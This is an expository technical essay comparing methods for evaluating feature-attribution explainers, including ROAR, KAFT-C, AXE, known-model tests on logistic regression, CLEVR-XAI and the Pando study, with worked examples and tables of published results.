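ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", changes the model most. Hooker and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of each image's pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
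4. Compare the accuracy with that for a random ranking. A good explainer should push it lower.

They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy is better. The two tests together required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each. Some of the ImageNet accuracies are below, in per cent. For comparison, a network trained on unaltered photographs reaches 76.68.

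| Ranking | Top 90 per cent removed ↓ | Only top 10 per cent kept ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient map | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | **71.03** |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | **10.41** | 53.38 |

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both compute gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these maps, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. Both lead the removal test by more than 50 points. The three basic explainers do worse than a random ranking, and Hooker and colleagues conclude that they are no better than guessing.

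The keeping test gives almost the opposite result. All three basic explainers beat the random ranking, and VarGrad comes last. Hooker and colleagues put less weight on this test because it separated the explainers less clearly. But both tests use the same attributions and retrain the network, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the disagreement. The tests can disagree because an explainer can find enough evidence for the network to recognise an object without finding all of it.

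### A different model

After retraining, a drop in accuracy can't be blamed on unfamiliarity with grey pixels, because the new network was trained on images that contain them. The objection is that the explanations were produced for the original model, not the new one. Hooker and colleagues accept this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the original model did not use those pixels or the remaining pixels contain the same information.

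The first part of this reply assumes that the original model used whatever was informative, which training does not guarantee. Rahnama adds that retraining is no longer a controlled experiment, because the result can depend on the replacement value and on new correlations among the replaced features. Hase and colleagues point out that ROAR can only evaluate a large set of explanations together, so a loan applicant could not use it to check whether the explanation of one refusal is accurate.

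The objection does not apply to a model trained from the start to accept masks, because the same model makes the decisions and is used to test the explanations. This is the main advantage of the methods by Hase and Madsen. However, they do not help someone who must explain decisions that an ordinary model has already made, because fine-tuning that model would produce a second model, which did not make those decisions.

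### Two identical features

Retraining can also hide the importance of a feature that has a duplicate. Suppose three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The label equals x₁, x₂ is a copy of x₁, and x₃ matches the label 70 per cent of the time. The original model has one hidden unit, which takes only x₁ as input, and an output layer that turns the unit's value into a label. Removing a feature sets it to 0, and a model with no information guesses. Three explainers each select one feature, and the table gives accuracy in per cent.

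| Feature named | Original model, feature removed ↓ | Retrained model, feature removed ↓ | Retrained model, only that feature kept ↑ | Only output layer retrained, only that feature kept ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (correct) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| x₂ (unused copy) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| x₃ (unused) | 100 | 100 | 70 | 50 |

Plain removal gives the right verdict here because the original model responds sensibly to a 0. ROAR cannot distinguish the three explainers because, when the evaluator removes x₁, the new model learns to use x₂ and is still always right.

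Removing two features can even favour the wrong explainer. A correct attribution gives zero to both x₂ and x₃, so the evaluator may remove x₃ after x₁, and accuracy stays at 100 per cent. If an explainer wrongly credits x₂, the evaluator removes both copies, x₁ and x₂, and accuracy falls to 70 per cent, so ROAR ranks that explainer higher.

Hooker and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend testing several levels of removal. A sudden drop in accuracy would reveal a group of duplicates, but not which copy the original model used. Running the explainer again after each removal, as Madsen and colleagues do, helps more. Once x₁ is gone, a retrained model must use x₂, so an accurate explainer identifies x₂ next and accuracy falls to 70 per cent. With ROAR, this grades the explainer on a series of different models, whereas masked training uses a single model that switches to x₂ when x₁ is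 missing.

### Keeping features instead of removing them

Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR rewards explainers for finding every informative feature in the data, when their task is to find the features that the model uses. Any informative features that remain, such as duplicates, can help the new network recover its accuracy. Cai and colleagues also emphasise what they call the *sign issue*. ROAR removes features in order from the most positive attribution to the most negative, so strongly negative features are removed last, and these may still help to identify the object.

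A feature can support a class and still receive a negative attribution for it. Suppose a patch of blue feathers adds 1 to the logit for "indigo bunting" and 2 to the logit for "jay". If the two classes are otherwise equal, the patch lowers the bunting probability from 50 to 27 per cent. It therefore gets a negative attribution for "bunting", so ROAR leaves it in the picture, where a new network can use it to recognise buntings.

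Some of Hooker and colleagues' results fit this account. When they squared the basic explainers' attributions, which ranks features by size regardless of sign, all three did slightly better than the random ranking. But they still did much worse than SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, so the sign issue cannot explain those two methods' lead. Part of that lead may come from the bias towards blurry maps that Song and colleagues found. They report the same bias in ROAD, a later variant of ROAR.

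Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked features instead of removing them. Their main test, KAFT-C, then retrains only the network's final classification layer. In the last column of the table for identical features, the explainer that names x₂ no longer gets a perfect score, because the frozen hidden unit cannot start using x₂. KAFT-C is also about 100 times faster than full retraining because it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes. A companion test removes features in order of attribution size, regardless of sign. The final grade is the area between the two tests' accuracy curves, and higher is better.

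| Network and data | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Smoothed integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 26.01 | 39.48 | **72.48** | not tested |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | **20.03** | not tested |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | **21.67** | not tested |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 | **30.07** |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 | **30.05** |

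Cai and colleagues expected, for theoretical reasons, that integrated gradients would win the first three comparisons, and they take its success as support for the new tests. This support is weak because the theory does not establish which explanations are correct for these networks. Integrated gradients also measures each pixel's contribution relative to the same replacement value that the tests use, which may give it an advantage.

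The low grade of integrated gradients on the Swin transformer raises the blame problem again. Cai and colleagues suggest that the explainer is at fault. They illustrate one possible cause with the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)². At the input (1, 1), setting either feature to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. But integrated gradients follows a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the output is always 0, so it gives both features a score of zero. Cai and colleagues do not show that this happens inside the transformer. The model could also be at fault, because its frozen layers might process some masked pictures badly. The smoothed version's high grade on the same network is evidence against that, but it is not conclusive, because smoothing also changes which pixels the evaluator keeps.

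### Grading without altered inputs

Rawal and colleagues avoid unfamiliar inputs with AXE, a method for tabular data that uses only the model's outputs on real cases. Suppose an explanation of a loan decision ranks income and age highest. The evaluator finds, for instance, the five real applicants closest in income and age, ignoring their other features, and takes the majority of the model's decisions about them. The explanation succeeds if that majority matches the decision being explained, and the explainer's score is its success rate over the dataset. Because AXE ranks features by the size of their importance scores, ignoring sign, it doesn't detect an explainer that gets every sign wrong.

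AXE is useful when someone has tried to deceive the evaluator. Rawal and colleagues tested it on ten models that based their decisions on a protected feature, such as race or sex, but had been altered so that LIME or SHAP would attribute those decisions to a harmless feature. AXE scored the correct explanation, which named the protected feature, higher than one that named a harmless feature for all ten models. A score based on changing the important features failed to do so for three models, and one based on changing the unimportant features failed for seven. On one German credit model, AXE gave the correct explanation 1.000 and the false one 0.680, while the score based on changing the important features gave the correct explanation 0.032 and the false one 0.148.

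The test favors AXE because the attack exploits methods that query the model on artificial inputs, which AXE does not do. Still, the test uses a realistic example of a model whose outputs on such inputs cannot be trusted.

However, AXE assumes that the important features are those that best predict the model's output on real data. In the example with identical features and many neighbours, it gives x₁ and x₂ 100 per cent each and x₃ 70 per cent, although the model uses only x₁. Similarly, in an audit where applicants' postcodes matched their race almost perfectly, an explanation that named the postcode would score about as well as one that named race, even if the model never used the postcode.

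## Testing explainers on models whose workings are known

In the repairs described so far, the evaluator infers what a model relied on from its behaviour. Rahnama prefers to start with a model so simple that its parameters show what it relied on. In this *known-model test*, the evaluator trains the model, derives the correct attribution from its parameters, runs an explainer on it as if it were a black box, and compares the two results. The evaluator therefore no longer uses the model as an oracle.

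### Deriving the answer from the log odds

The main example is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and an intercept w₀, and converts the sum into a probability:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_M x_M)).

The probability does not split into one part per feature, because the effect of each feature on it depends on the others. But dividing the probability of class 1 by that of class 0 and taking the logarithm gives the log odds, which do split:

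log [P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x)] = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_M x_M.

Each product w_m x_m is that feature's *additive score*. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) proposed using these scores as the correct answers when testing explainers, in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*. They derived similar scores for naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class. If a feature's value is 20 times as probable in one class as in the other, its score is log 20, or about 3.

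Some evaluators use the weights alone. Rahnama objects that the weights are the same for every input, whereas an attribution should explain one prediction. Rahnama and colleagues illustrate the difference with a logistic regression trained on the logical AND of two binary inputs. Both weights are 0.422 and the intercept is 0.69. For the input (1, 0), the additive scores are 0.422 and 0, while the weights give both features 0.422.

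With these numbers, though, the model outputs class 1 for all four inputs, so it has not learned AND. Even for (0, 0), the probability of class 1 is 67 per cent. The additive scores still describe this model correctly because they come from its parameters, but an answer key based on AND would not.

### When only the rule behind the data is known

The rule that generated the data can be an unreliable answer key because the trained network may not follow it, as happened in *AttributionLab*. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) assumes that the network's decisions depend on the geometric shapes it adds to busy *Where's Waldo?* pictures. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines the correct attribution by what influences the model's prediction, even if that is a spurious correlation. It uses synthetic data in which researchers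 can remove a feature without creating an unnatural input.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced the best-known image test of this kind. Its 10,000 computer-generated pictures each show three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the explanation is scored against the set of pixels belonging to that sphere. The pictures are unaltered and resemble the training data, so unfamiliar inputs cannot distort the result.

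The network answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues measured the share of each map's relevance that fell on the right object. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation scored 0.85, integrated gradients 0.71 and the plain gradient 0.49. They had tuned each explainer on the same test, which may favour explainers with more settings to adjust.

These scores assume that the network relies mainly on the object in the question. To check this, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only by using that object. The scores hardly changed, so Arras and colleagues conclude that the network focuses on the target object whatever the question. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from the explainers under test. The network may also need the other objects, since finding the tiny cyan sphere involves ruling them out.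 An explainer that correctly gave those objects some credit would score lower.

The network also affects the scores in other ways. When Arras and colleagues kept only predictions with more than 99.999 per cent confidence, the score for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation rose from 0.85 to 0.90. When they kept only large target objects, the plain gradient's score rose from 0.49 to 0.82. They attribute such changes partly to the difficulty of the questions, although a large object is also easier for a map to hit.

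### The least stable explainer can be the most accurate

These doubts about what the model learned don't apply to the 2021 study. Rahnama and colleagues trained logistic regression and naive Bayes models on 20 tabular datasets and compared LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI) with the additive scores. LPI replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in output. All three methods explained the log odds.

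They measured accuracy in three ways. Rank correlation compares only the order of the features by size, cosine similarity compares the directions of the two lists of numbers, and Euclidean similarity depends on the distance between them. They also calculated a continuity score, as well as removal scores using the five highest-ranked features.

| Average over 20 datasets | Logistic: LIME | Logistic: SHAP | Logistic: LPI | Bayes: LIME | Bayes: SHAP | Bayes: LPI |
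|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation ↑ | 0.497 | 0.396 | **0.550** | 0.552 | 0.401 | **0.629** |
| Cosine similarity ↑ | **0.702** | 0.598 | 0.646 | **0.741** | 0.469 | 0.692 |
| Euclidean similarity ↑ | **0.397** | 0.385 | 0.394 | **0.278** | 0.253 | 0.274 |
| Removal score, important features ↑ | 0.108 | 0.086 | **0.122** | 0.096 | 0.117 | **0.257** |
| Removal score, other features ↓ | 0.038 | 0.049 | **0.033** | 0.084 | 0.082 | **0.061** |
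| Continuity score ↓ | 2.170 | **0.172** | 0.191 | 2.621 | **0.441** | 0.896 |

Rahnama and colleagues describe LIME as the least robust explainer but the most accurate by the cosine and Euclidean measures, and conclude that robustness and accuracy are "orthogonal". Their paper swaps the labels of the two measures in one place, but LIME leads on both either way.

For logistic regression, both removal scores rank the explainers in the same order as rank correlation does: LPI, LIME, SHAP. This makes sense because a removal score depends only on which features rank highest. LIME's reputation as the least robust explainer comes mainly from its continuity score, which is more than 12 times SHAP's for logistic regression.

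With an additive model, we can also calculate the correct continuity score. If the weights are 2 and −1, raising the first feature by 0.1 raises its additive score by 0.2, a ratio of 2. No change to the input gives a higher ratio, so the correct continuity score is 2. An explainer that scored 0.5 would be too stable. Exact SHAP values would also score 2, because they differ from the additive scores only by a constant for each feature. SHAP's figures in the table are therefore probably closer to correct than LIME's. Both explainers were tested on the same models, so most of LIME's extra instability must come from LIME.

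The noise in this test was also large. Rahnama and colleagues rescaled the numerical features to a standard deviation of 1 and then drew the noise from a standard normal distribution, so a noisy copy could differ from the original as much as one person's record differs from another's.

LIME's lead in accuracy is fragile too. For logistic regression, SHAP beat LIME on both cosine and Euclidean similarity when Rahnama and colleagues scaled the features in either of two other ways. The study shows that a continuity score and an accuracy score can favour different explainers even when the model is simple and well behaved, so a more reliable oracle would not remove the disagreement.

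The choice of accuracy measure also matters, but the published example of this is wrong. Rahnama compares the correct scores (0.32, 0.20, 0.42) with two explanations, (0.21, 0.10, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.30, 0.12), and says the first is better by rank correlation but the second is better by distance and cosine similarity. The first is actually better on all three measures, with a distance of 0.18 rather than 0.33 and a cosine similarity of 0.99 rather than 0.82. Other numbers do show the measures disagreeing. If the correct scores are (0.50, 0.40), the explanation (0.45, 0.46) is close but in the wrong order, while (5, 1) is far away but in the right order.

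### Contributions measured from different starting points

An explainer can fail a known-model test without making a mistake. Suppose a logistic regression has weights (2, −1) and no intercept, and the features' averages over the dataset are (1, 0). For the input (1, 1), the additive scores are (2, −1). If SHAP measures contributions relative to the averages, it gives 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 for the first feature and −1 × (1 − 0) = −1 for the second.

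Both answers are exact. The log odds are 1 for this input, 0 for the input (0, 0) and 2 for the average input. The additive scores account for the difference between 1 and 0, and the SHAP values account for the difference between 1 and 2. But the two lists rank the features in opposite orders, so SHAP would get a rank correlation of −1, the worst possible.

Which explainer gets a perfect score generally depends on which explanation is used as the answer key. The table includes a second input to show how the weights differ from the additive scores.

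| Answer key | Input (1, 1) | Input (0, 2) | Explainer that matches it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | Gradient |
| Additive scores | (2, −1) | (0, −2) | Gradient multiplied by the input |
| Contributions measured from the averages | (0, −1) | (−2, −2) | SHAP with the averages as its reference |

Rahnama and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They grant that infinitely many lists of numbers add up to the same log odds, but argue that the parameters reveal the only decomposition that the model uses. However, that decomposition depends on where zero falls on each feature's scale. Suppose a model's log odds are 0.1 times the temperature in Celsius, minus 2. At 20 degrees, temperature has an additive score of 2. Rewritten in Fahrenheit, the model makes the same predictions, but the score becomes 3.78 and the intercept falls to −3.78.

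The published results show signs of this effect. The three ways of rescaling the data put zero in different places, and SHAP's rank correlation with the additive scores for logistic regression changed sharply. Pima Indians is a set of medical records. Spambase consists mostly of word frequencies in emails, and most of these are usually zero.

| Rescaling | Value that becomes zero | SHAP on Pima Indians | SHAP on Spambase |
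|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mean | 0.856 | 0.244 |
| Robust | Median | 0.985 | 0.967 |
| Min-max | Minimum | 0.554 | 0.883 |

We would expect these figures if SHAP measured contributions from a point near the median, because its values would then match the additive scores when the median is zero. In Spambase the minimum is usually also the median, which would explain why min-max rescaling works almost as well there. The models' accuracy barely changed, so SHAP's low grade of 0.244 is probably due more to the position of zero than to the quality of SHAP's explanations.

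The code that produced LPI's figures may not have followed its published formula. On a logistic regression, that formula gives the feature's weight times the gap between the feature's average and its value. After standard rescaling the average is zero, so on a dataset with only numerical features, such as Pima Indians, LPI should match the size of the additive scores perfectly. Its rank correlation there was 0.593. The code may, for example, have averaged the size of the changes regardless of their direction.

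The starting point matters for images too. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 on CLEVR-XAI when it started from a grey image but only 0.27 when it started from a black one. When the starting image is black, the grey background counts as a change that may have affected the output, so the map can give it credit. Arras and colleagues treat black as a poor setting, which is fair for their purpose, but the map may accurately show what changed the output relative to a black image.

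The additive scores also give no importance to a feature whose value is zero, because they multiply that value by a weight. After standard rescaling, a feature's average is zero, so these scores ignore features at their average, as do removal scores that use the average as the replacement value. *XAI-Units* illustrates why this can matter with a model that predicts heart failure. A heart rate of zero is decisive for that model, so a good explainer should give it a large attribution, but an additive score gives it none.

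The known-model test therefore rules out the model as the cause of a poor score, but the answer key may be at fault instead. That problem is easier to deal with than an unreliable oracle because the evaluator can state the starting point, give the explainer the same one, and check whether the disagreement disappears. In the example above, SHAP returns (2, −1) when its starting point is zero.

### One answer key for different models

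In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (January 2026), Rawal, Delaney and colleagues raised another objection to answer keys. People often want explanations to help them choose between models that make similar predictions in different ways, and Rawal and colleagues argue that comparing explanations with an ideal answer hides those differences. In their example, one linear model has weights (0.7, 0.3) and another has (0.5, 0.3), so the first feature is 2.3 times as important as the second in one model and 1.7 times as important in the other. But the common scores check only the features' order and signs, which are the same in both models, so any explanation gets the same grade for both.

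The objection is correct about those scores, but not about every answer key derived from a model. A distance measure separates the two models, because the explanation (0.7, 0.3) is exactly right for one and off by 0.2 for the other. Additive scores can also separate them by rank. For the input (1, 2), the scores are (0.7, 0.6) for the first model and (0.5, 0.6) for the second, so the features rank in opposite orders.

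The objection is more serious for image tests. Rawal and colleagues point out that many networks can use different pixels to recognise the same object. CLEVR-XAI uses the same mask for every network, so an explainer can't score higher for showing that two networks work differently. Their alternative, AXE, needs no answer key but cannot detect unused copies of a feature.

### From additive models to deep networks

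Rahnama accepts that an explainer may work on a simple model and fail on a complex one. Rahnama and colleagues therefore present their test as a sanity check for rejecting bad explainers early. The check still requires care, because the exact SHAP values in the example above would have failed it.

Results do not always carry over between simple models either. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, extended the study to 40 datasets and added linear regression. LIME and SHAP passed on linear regression but often failed on logistic regression and naive Bayes. The form of the function cannot explain why linear and logistic regression differed, because the log odds of a logistic regression have the same form as the output of a linear regression. The datasets might explain it, since those for linear regression had 3 to 15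 features, while those for classification had up to 58 and most of them included categories such as occupation.

In deep networks, features can interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) derived the correct attributions for several kinds of model with additive structure, including neural networks. All the explainers they tested eventually gave wrong attributions, especially when the features interacted.

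Even when a model's workings are fully known, there may be no single correct explanation to test an explainer against if the model's features interact. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) notes that no unique additive explanation can perfectly describe a model with non-additive parts. For example, a model that multiplies two features outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). Shapley values with a baseline of zero give each feature 0.5, because neither has any effect without the other. The gradient multiplied by the input gives each feature 1, because doubling either one would double the output.

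*XAI-Units* tests such behaviour one piece at a time, using small neural networks whose weights the researchers set by hand. In one network, a category such as "old" or "young" changes how much weight a person's salary receives. In another, some features add the same amount to every class's logit. The softmax cancels these additions, so the features should get no credit for the predicted probabilities. The researchers argue that hand-built networks avoid the blame problem, and their tests uncovered a discrepancy in a popular software library's implementation of an explainer. But the tests have no complete answer key for some behaviours, such as general logical formulas. The image tests also assume that a trained network uses the object and not the background, which is also the assumption behind CLEVR-XAI.

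### Planting a rule in a language model

A more ambitious approach is to train a known rule into a large model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this with 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Each copy learned to answer yes or no to descriptions with ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, according to a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the fields. They kept only copies that were more than 95 per cent accurate, and tested each one on inputs it answered correctly.

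Zhong and colleagues then gave another language model ten of a copy's answers, usually with the output of one interpretability tool, and had it infer the rule. They measured how well the inferred rule predicted the copy's other answers and how well it identified the right fields (F1, where 100 is perfect). These are the averages for copies trained not to explain their answers.

| Information added to the ten answers | Accuracy of predictions (%) | Identification of fields (F1, %) |
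|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 73.6 |
| RelP, a method related to gradients | **79.7** | **78.4** |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 60.2 |

Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into many features, and circuit tracing follows how such features influence one another. Neither method helped reliably. Even RelP's identification score fell from 98.6 per cent for rules with one field to 56.7 per cent for rules with four.

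A poor result could come from the language model that interprets the tool's output, so Zhong and colleagues also tested the tools' numbers directly. The gradient and RelP gave a higher score to a field in the rule than to one outside it at least 79 per cent of the time. The sparse autoencoders did so about 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The interpreter therefore isn't the only reason some tools did badly.

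Pando only partly qualifies as a known-model test. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the copies represent their rules internally as decision trees, so the answer key describes the copies' behaviour, not their computation. The key lists the fields that matter to the rule as a whole, but a listed field may make no difference on a particular input, because both of its branches can lead to the same answer. The test can therefore show whether an explainer finds the right fields, but not whether its numbers for a single prediction are correct. The main comparison leaves out LIME and SHAP, so it does not show whether their results on linear models carry over to language models.
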